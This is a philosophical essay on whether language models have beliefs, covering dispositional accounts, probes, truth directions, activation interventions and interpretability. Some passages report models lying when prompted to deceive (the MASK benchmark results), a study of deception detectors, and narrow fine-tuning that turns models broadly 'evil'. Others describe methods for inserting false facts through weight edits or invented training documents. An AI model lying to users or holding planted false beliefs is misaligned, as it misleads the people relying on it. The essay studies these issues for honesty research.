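In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that the better language models get at mimicking human language, the more tempted we are to see them as more human than they are. He thought that words like "knows", "believes" and "thinks" add to the temptation. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan (2024) discussed the suggestion that these systems merely role-play. On his picture, a model plays a range of characters at once rather than one definite character, and the conversation gradually narrows the range.

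He has illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person who says she has thought of an object is normally committed to it from then on. If a model says the same and you regenerate its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. In that case, it hadn't thought of a particular object. This is a good reason to deny that the model believed* at the start that the object was, say, a violin, but not to deny that it believes* that Paris is in France, since it gives the same answer when that question is repeated. A model that first writes its choice in notes it can consult later will also name the same object each time.

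A human actor who plays a villain has his own beliefs, and if the theatre catches fire he stops acting and runs. It is less clear that there is anyone behind the part a language model plays. There may be only the network, which can produce any number of characters, with no bias toward any of them. But someone who says that the assistant only pretends to believe that Paris is in France should be able to say what would happen if it stopped pretending. If it would never stop, and all its dispositions to speak and infer would stay the same, then the pretence is no objection to saying that it has a belief*.

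The charge of imitation has more force when we ask about consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* notes that when an animal behaves as if in pain, nobody supposes that it learned to do so by copying creatures in pain. A language model learned to write from text by people who had feelings and described them, so it would describe feelings whether or not it had any. Its descriptions are therefore poor evidence for the conscious experience that Schwitzgebel includes in the profile alongside behaviour. Imitation weakens the evidence for the behavioural part much less, since children also pick up most of their opinions about geography from other people and end up believing them.

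### Which thing has the belief?

Dispositions have to belong to something. Suppose Cynthia tells a chatbot that she has four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge, and when she later asks it for a shopping list, it leaves out beer. Meanwhile the same model is conducting thousands of other conversations in which it would output nothing about her fridge. It is therefore unclear what believes* that she has beer.

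In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the candidates for what would hold a language model's beliefs. One is the model itself, meaning the network's structure together with its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Chalmers rejects it because a model in this sense is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, writing as interpretationists, agree that no single set of beliefs and desires predicts everything a model does. The hardware is no better a candidate, because a company may process successive messages of one conversation in New York, Texas and California, while each machine also handles many other conversations.

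The remaining candidates are tied to a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin define a virtual instance as the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. Because a company can switch to a different model halfway through, Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, a series of instances that each inherit the conversation so far from the one before. In his abstract for the Simons Foundation's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the things we talk to as virtual entities bound to such threads of memory.

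Jonathan Birch thinks even this is an illusion. He argues that nothing persists between one step of a conversation and the next except the transcript and the same weights, and that this is too little to make one continuing mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network carries forward far more than the transcript. As it processes each piece of text, it stores lists of numbers that later steps can use. In Llama 3 70B, a small model by current standards, the prediction made at the 101st piece of text draws on 64,000 connections to earlier pieces. Birch could answer that the same weights would compute the same numbers again from the same transcript, so the numbers add nothing independent of the transcript and weights. Neither argument decides the matter for a dispositionalist, who only needs the conversation to have a stable enough pattern of responses.

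Beckmann and Butlin also think personas deserve more attention. When developers train a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code, it can turn broadly "evil" in conversations that have nothing to do with code. This suggests that a model's dispositions come in bundles, each belonging to a character. They therefore propose two further candidates, a persona within a single conversation and a persona of the model as a whole, and argue that neither is easy to dismiss.

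The beliefs need not all belong to one of these candidates. The belief that Paris is the capital of France shows up in nearly every conversation and persona, so we can harmlessly ascribe it to the model, but the belief that Cynthia has beer shows up in only one conversation. Smolin and Wilder's experiment with separate pieces of reasoning also suggests this. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers given after another, but answers given after the same piece were usually better predictors.

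If we want a single believer that can combine its beliefs, though, the conversation is the best choice. It is the only place where the system both has Cynthia's information and draws on what the model learned in training, for example that Lucky Lager is a beer and that four bottles won't be enough for twelve guests.

### Testing a model for lies

Whether language models have the dispositions of a believer matters in practice when researchers test whether models lie. A false answer may just be a mistake, so such a test has to compare a model's output with its belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending that someone accept it as true. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives when it is not under pressure to deceive, provided that it answers related questions consistently.

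Ren and colleagues first give the model a reason to state something false, such as a request for a press statement that would look better with a different figure for the poverty rate. They then ask about the same fact three times in a neutral way, adding two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no matter. A second model extracts any definite answer from each reply, and a program compares the answers. If the neutral answers disagree, or the model has no answer, it counts as having no belief, and nothing it said under pressure counts as a lie. Among ten well-known models of early 2025, the share of lies ran from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, though these scores are now out of date. Ren and colleagues also found that models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest, which shows why it matters to measure accuracy and honesty separately.

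The procedure is close to a test for belief*, and Smolin and Wilder say that their results help to justify it, since it makes sense only if models have beliefs that researchers can elicit. Their results show that strong models answer neutral questions coherently, but not that a model *still* has the belief while it is writing the press statement, which MASK also assumes. One could instead say that the model has no stable belief about the poverty rate, because its answer depends on who is asking. Ren and colleagues exclude inconsistent answers to neutral questions and treat inconsistency under pressure as dishonesty. We would usually judge a person the same way, because we assume that a press officer who gives the right figure in private still remembers it at work.

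In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that some prompts seem to change what a language model believes, so a model that contradicts its answer from another conversation may still be answering honestly. They also discuss an example from MASK in which the model plays a press officer and gives a false figure. It is unclear whether the model is trying to mislead anybody or is following an instruction to play a part. If the believer is the persona, the press officer might sincerely believe the figure, and there would be no lie. If the believer is the whole conversation, and the conversation still has the dispositions that go with the right figure, there would be a lie.

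A false statement can also mislead when whatever produced it has no beliefs about the audience. Smith and colleagues compare a poker player, who bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to think, with a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. We could test this by checking whether it stops whining when its owner is obviously sceptical. Researchers can run a similar test on a model by varying the prompt's description of the reader. They can also ask follow-up questions in the same conversation to check whether the correct figure still guides any of the model's answers. But a model that was lying skilfully would keep those answers consistent with the lie, which is one reason researchers have tried to read models' beliefs from their internal activity instead.

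## Does finding a representation inside a model show that it believes something?

Researchers can record every number in a model's network, which is a more complete record than any neuroscientist can get from a brain. It is harder to say which of those numbers, if any, amount to a belief. Philosophers were already arguing about this when neural networks were small enough to fit on a single page.

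### Sixteen propositions in one small network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, described a network they had trained to sort sixteen propositions into true ones, such as "dogs have fur", and false ones, such as "fish have legs". The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each proposition was entered as eight binary digits for the animal and eight for the feature, so "dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. A learning procedure adjusted the connection strengths until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also gave the right answers for "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", which weren't in its training.

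If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, such a network has 68 connections, each with a numerical strength, and five biases, which are numbers that make particular units easier or harder to activate. Ramsey and colleagues couldn't point to any of these numbers, or any group of them, as the network's record that dogs have fur. Each answer depends on many of the numbers, which also affect many other answers. They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus "fish have eggs". Its numbers differed from the first network's in many places, but no particular difference represented the new proposition.

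Ramsey and colleagues thought this was a problem because common sense treats beliefs as separate states that can each cause things individually. Suppose a butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel has closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both, and we assume that there is a fact about which. But the network uses the same connections to answer every question, so it seems to make no sense to ask which stored proposition was active. They concluded that *if* human memory works like this, there are no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston.

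They also considered a suggestion that dispositionalists might like, that the belief that dogs have fur could be the network's lasting disposition to produce a certain pattern of activity in its four hidden units when "dogs have fur" goes in. They answered that such dispositions can't be active one at a time either, so we can't use them to identify what Clouseau relied on. This objection won't trouble a dispositionalist who never took beliefs to be parts of a mechanism. She can ask, as with Cynthia's trip to the kitchen, whether Clouseau would still have accused the butler if he had learned that the hotel was open.

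### Separate items at another level

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, replied that a representation can be spread over a whole network and still have effects of its own. Something that counts as one item in one science may not be a unit in a more basic science. Her example was the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which plays a distinct role in heredity even if its chemical structure is of no special interest to chemists. Biochemists had traced the disease to a single changed amino acid in the 1950s, so a computer file is a better example. The computer may scatter the file across the disk, but you can still delete it without affecting the others. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that finding such a hidden arrangement in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to find one.

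Forster and Saidel's *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (online 2008) offered a small network as a counterexample. According to Egan, one could add or delete a single representation in the network even though that representation was distributed. A sceptic could ask whether a representation that one can add or delete so neatly is really distributed.

Experiments on large models give better evidence. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how a language model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found an intermediate pattern of activity that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model output "Sacramento" instead. So researchers can ask whether information about Texas contributed to a particular answer, the kind of question Ramsey and colleagues thought made no sense for a distributed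 network.

This still doesn't show where the model stores the information that Dallas is in Texas. Kevin Meng and colleagues had shown in 2022 that altering the weights in one layer could make a model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. But in 2025 Stewart Slocum and colleagues found that a "fact" inserted this way often failed to affect related answers or to survive a challenge. Further training on many invented documents that took the fact for granted often worked much better, though not when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world. It seems that one can give a model a single new belief, or something like one, but not by writing it into one place in the model.

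### How a probe works

As a language model processes text, each layer turns each word, or part of a word, into a new list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a separate and much simpler program that researchers train to read something from these lists. To make a probe for truth, they do roughly the following:

1. They collect sentences that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly".
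2. They run each sentence through the model and copy the activations from one layer, usually at the last word.
3. They train the probe to predict "true" or "false" from the activations alone, without seeing the sentence.
4. They test it on sentences that they left out of the training.

The most common kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

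$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. We can treat each list of activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Then *w* is a direction in that space, and the probability is higher the further the point lies in that direction. Researchers therefore call this a "truth direction".

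A successful probe shows that a simple calculation can extract information from the activations about which sentences are true. It doesn't show that the model takes those sentences to be true. A doctor can tell from a blood sample that Cynthia is short of iron even if Cynthia has no idea. The probe may also be detecting something other than truth. For well-known facts, the true sentences are also the ones that most people accept and that anyone can check online. A model writing a flat-earther's speech has to keep track of what the flat-earther would assert, and a probe trained on ordinary sentences might detect that instead.

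What a probe can recover also depends on how researchers label the data. Researchers trained a network on the moves of the board game Othello without showing it a board. Simple probes recovered the position much better when the researchers labelled each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Someone who had tried only the colour labels would have underestimated how much information about the position the network contained.

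### Four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four conditions that an internal representation should meet before we call it belief-like. Each is a matter of degree:

- Accuracy. On questions where we would expect the model to be right, the representation should mostly mark true sentences as true.
- Coherence. It should treat a sentence and its negation as opposites, handle combinations such as "A and B", and give the same result when someone rewords a sentence.
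- Uniformity. The same way of reading it should work for different subjects, from cities to numbers.
- Use. The model should tend to use it, in the way one uses a belief, to determine what it outputs.

A probe's accuracy alone isn't enough to show that a model believes something. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that could tell true from false sentences about common facts more than 80% of the time. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the sentences contained "not". When they tested the probes on negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

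Later work suggests how this might happen. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a finding by Lennart Bürger and colleagues that models represent truth along two directions. One is general, and the other reverses when the sentence is negative. We can write this as

$$h \approx m + \tau g + \tau p\,q$$

where *m* is an average, *g* the general direction and *q* the one that reverses. τ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negative one. In affirmative sentences, truth therefore shows up along *g + q*, which is all that a probe trained on them can learn. In negative sentences it shows up along *g − q*. How well the probe separates true from false negative sentences then depends on

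$$(g+q)\cdot(g-q) = |g|^2 - |q|^2$$

If *g* and *q* are equally long, this is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If *q* is longer, the probe labels true negative sentences as false and false ones as true. A probe trained on both affirmative and negative sentences can find *g* and avoid the problem.

Coherence is attractive because we can test it without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, but a coherent representation shouldn't mark both "even" and "odd" as probable. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea to train a probe without telling it which sentences were true. However, what is true in some imaginary world is also perfectly coherent, and what most Westerners believe is roughly coherent, so we can't use coherence to tell whether the probe has found one of these instead of the truth.

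The evidence is mixed on uniformity, that is, on whether a model represents truth the same way across subjects and kinds of statement. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found different truth directions even for affirmative and negative statements about cities, though they also argued that large models have a clear linear representation of truth. In 2025 Yuntai Bao and colleagues found that some models have no consistent truth direction, but that more capable models represent truth more consistently, especially with negation. Their probes, trained on simple statements, also worked on logical combinations and on questions. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that requiring uniformity is partly for our convenience. If a model kept track of truth in a different way for each subject, it might still have beliefs, but we would have no single place to read them.

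Researchers test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and checking how the model's behaviour changes. Suppose a model recommends the cheaper of two record players, which cost $50 and $75. If researchers push its activations for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity and it then recommends the $75 one "because it is cheaper", the model was probably using those activations. A specific change like this is better evidence than a general decline in performance, which might only show that the researchers had damaged the network.

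This last condition is dispositional. Saying that a model uses a representation as a belief means saying how its outputs and inferences would change if the representation were different. A representation that was accurate, coherent and uniform but had no such effects would be like the removable screen in Stich's head. Representationalists can accept this without conceding anything, since they have always said that an inner sentence must play the right causal role. But it means that finding something inside a model isn't enough to show that the model has a belief.

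Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein reached a similar result in 2024. They argued that language models have internal representations according to several leading theories, including those that require a state to carry information or share the structure of what it represents. They found the evidence inconclusive on whether models also have robust enough dispositions to act.

### Paris against New York

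*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether a model uses its representations. The researchers gave two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, questions that the models could already answer correctly, and added a false suggestion. A typical prompt attributed the claim that the capital of France is New York to an encyclopedia, then asked for the capital. Each model wrote out some reasoning before its final answer.

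To measure how strongly each city was present, the researchers copied the activations at many points in the reasoning. They inserted each copy into a second run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model wrote about Paris, they counted Paris as present at that point. A model's score was the proportion of points where they found Paris minus the proportion where they found New York.

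A positive score went with the true answer and a negative score with the false one. Gemma's median score was 0.45 when there was no false suggestion and −0.35 when the prompt asserted the false answer. Llama's fell from 0.61 to 0.21. Mentioning the false answer in a neutral sentence had a much smaller effect. The researchers then added activations for the losing city back into the reasoning. In tests on the two models, this shifted the balance towards that city in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. A second task, which asked what a pronoun referred to, gave a similar range.

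A "success" here means that the gap between the model's scores for the two answers moved in the expected direction, even if its answer stayed the same. The measure also tracks two words through reasoning that usually mentions both, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave comparing the internal readings with the written text to future work. So the study is good evidence that something inside the models affects which city they favour, but weaker evidence that it is a belief about France.

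This difference matters because, as Friedman and Duede point out, people sometimes accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it. Cynthia may think that four bottles will probably be enough for her guests, but since running out would be embarrassing, she plans the evening on the assumption that they won't be. While she plans, this assumption guides what she does and fits with her other assumptions, much as a belief would. We can tell that she doesn't believe it because she would drop it if the stakes changed. A belief should depend on the evidence and stay roughly the same from one setting to another.

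The results for Gemma and Llama suggest that the measure may be picking up acceptance. Attributing the false answer to Encyclopaedia Britannica instead of an anonymous Reddit post lowered Gemma's median score by 0.18 and Llama's by 0.07. Instructing the models to treat the user as authoritative, and not to trust their own knowledge, lowered the scores by about 0.48 and 0.14, even though an instruction isn't evidence about the capital of France in the way a reliable source is. This doesn't prove that the models were only going along with the user, because the instruction may simply have had a stronger influence. But to isolate belief, a study would have to show that the measure stays the same when only the instructions change.

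### What a model is about to output

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a different way of reading a model, the "Jacobian lens". It measures how each pattern of activations affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts (Bownds 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. The lens picks out the concepts that the model is poised to put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare these concepts to the small part of our mental activity that we can describe and reason with deliberately, while most processing goes on without our knowledge. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists whose theory inspired the comparison, note in *Does Claude possess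 a conscious global workspace?* that the reportable patterns occupy a band of intermediate layers.

Being poised to output something is a disposition, so this method defines what it finds partly by how the model would use it. If Gurnee and colleagues are right that the model can report these patterns, reason with them and put them to different uses, they resemble occurrent thoughts more than an ordinary truth direction does. But we can know which concepts are ready for use without knowing what the model takes to be true. A model poised to output "Paris" might be about to write that Paris is the capital of France or that a guest has never been to Paris. A standing belief should also last when nothing related to it is active.

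### Keeping a log of a model's thoughts

David Chalmers makes a similar distinction in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025). Propositional interpretability is the attempt to find out both what a system represents and what attitude it has to it. He argues that knowing which concepts a system is using isn't enough, because if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system could be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because believing that a war has broken out is very different from having a war as a goal.

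Chalmers's central challenge is "thought logging", building a system that records another system's most relevant attitudes over time. For a model helping Cynthia prepare for her party, part of the log might read: "Goal: enough beer for twelve. Belief: she has four bottles. Supposition: if half the guests drive, eight more will do." Chalmers expects this to take a long time but thinks partial progress is possible. He places occurrent thoughts in a network's activations and standing beliefs in its weights. This is close to the suggestion that Ramsey and colleagues rejected in 1990, though Chalmers doesn't need each belief to be a separate part of the network.

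He relates the project to a problem from David Lewis. In 1974, Lewis asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means if we knew every physical fact about him. Davidson had set a harder version in which we know only how Karl behaves. With a language model we are nearly in the position Lewis described, since we have all its weights and activations.

Friedman and Duede doubt that this helps as much as it seems to. They give the example of Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who use a list of eight features to defend the claim that language models have desires. Something that desires an outcome typically does what it believes will bring that outcome about, has its attention drawn to information that bears on it, takes pleasure in seeming to get it, and so on. It needs enough of these features, but not all of them. The features belong to the whole system in its surroundings,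 so finding a pattern of activations marked "goal" would do very little to show whether the model has a desire. Friedman and Duede conclude that even perfect access to a model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient to show what it wants.

This is too strong in one sense. A model's weights determine how likely it is to produce any given output in reply to any input. If belief and desire depend only on such dispositions, complete knowledge of the weights would be enough to settle what the model believes and desires. But nobody can work out the dispositions by reading billions of numbers, so in practice researchers have to run the model on many inputs, which amounts to observing its behaviour. Friedman and Duede want to keep the internal tools and use them alongside severe tests of behaviour in varied settings. Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because they thought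 behaviour gave too little evidence, but Smolin and Wilder's bets have since shown that it can give a good deal.

Looking inside a model can still show how it would behave in situations nobody has tested. Two models might give the same answers in every test so far, even though one model's answers depend on what is true and the other's depend on the examiner's opinions. If researchers find a pattern inside the second model that tracks those opinions, and removing it changes the model's answers, they can predict how the model would respond to an examiner with different opinions.

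Another objection is that there may be no unique list of attitudes to log. The entry "she has four bottles" could as well have been "she has fewer than five". People's behaviour often allows more than one interpretation, and a model's may too. This would be a serious problem if the log were supposed to list items in the network. But a log can be selective, and two logs might differ without either being wrong, as when two officers record the same voyage. Chalmers asks only for the most relevant attitudes, and he is willing to replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories if those explain more.

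A fair way to test a log would be to check whether people who read it predict what the model does next better than people who read only the conversation. If two logs always led to the same predictions, they would differ only in how they express the same information, like a temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

### The secret object

Suppose a model outputs "I have thought of an object. Guess what it is." You ask eight questions and learn that the object is made of wood, has strings and is small enough to carry. Before the model outputs the object's name, a researcher reads its activations and finds a representation of "violin". The researcher might be too quick to record this as a belief that the chosen object is a violin.

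But as in Shanahan's game of twenty questions, the model may not have chosen anything, and "violin" may only be the word it is most likely to output now, after eight answers that fit a violin. The reading would be the same in both cases. The researcher couldn't tell them apart with the Jacobian lens at this late stage either, because the model is just as ready to output "violin" whether it chose the word earlier or is choosing it now. So the researcher needs evidence from earlier in the game.

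She could replay the game from just after the announcement with different questions, instead of regenerating only the final answer. The model's state at that point is the same each time, apart from tiny calculation errors, so if it had really settled on a violin, every replay should end with a violin.

The test is especially clear with numbers. A tester asks a model to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asks about a different number in each of ten separate replays: whether it is 1, whether it is 2, and so on. If the model has a number in mind, it should answer yes in exactly one replay and no in the others, and do the same when the whole test is repeated. In 2025 Jen-tse Huang and colleagues used games of this kind on seventeen models and repeatedly got inconsistent answers. Those models are old now, but the test would work just as well on new ones.

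Passing the test isn't conclusive, because a model might prefer violins so strongly that it arrives at one afresh every time. To rule this out, the researcher could look for "violin" in the activations at the announcement, change it to "drum", and make no later edits. If the model had made a choice and was relying on it, it should now answer no when asked whether the object has strings, and reveal a drum at the end. If it was going to work out an answer only later, the change should make little difference. The researcher should first try this on a model that has written its choice in private notes, to check that the method can detect a choice when there is one.

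### "The model's belief is this direction"

Researchers who find a truth direction sometimes call it the model's belief. Taken literally, this is wrong even if representationalism is true. The direction is the same for every sentence the probe can read, so it can't be the belief that Paris is the capital of France, or any other particular belief. It is more like the belief box than like a belief in the box, since lying far along it at most marks a sentence as one the model takes to be true.

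The phrase also invites the errors called reification. Using it attributes a belief to a pattern of activations, when the belief belongs to the model, or to the model in one conversation. It can also lead readers to confuse a way of measuring with the thing measured. A probe trained on other sentences may find a somewhat different direction that predicts the labels just as well, but this would not mean that the model had two beliefs about Paris.

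People often say "the model's belief is this direction" without being misled, just as a nurse can call a patient "the broken leg in bed six" without confusing the patient with the leg. The phrase is harmless if it is short for something like "when we change the activations along this direction, the model answers, infers and plans as if different things were true". Someone who means this can say which tests would show that she was wrong, and will stop using the phrase for a model that fails them. The phrase does harm when people rely on a probe's reading instead of those tests. For example, a bank might ask a model why it turned down an applicant, find that a probe marked the explanation as true, and conclude that the model was being honest, when the probe had learned only to recognise explanations that most people accept.
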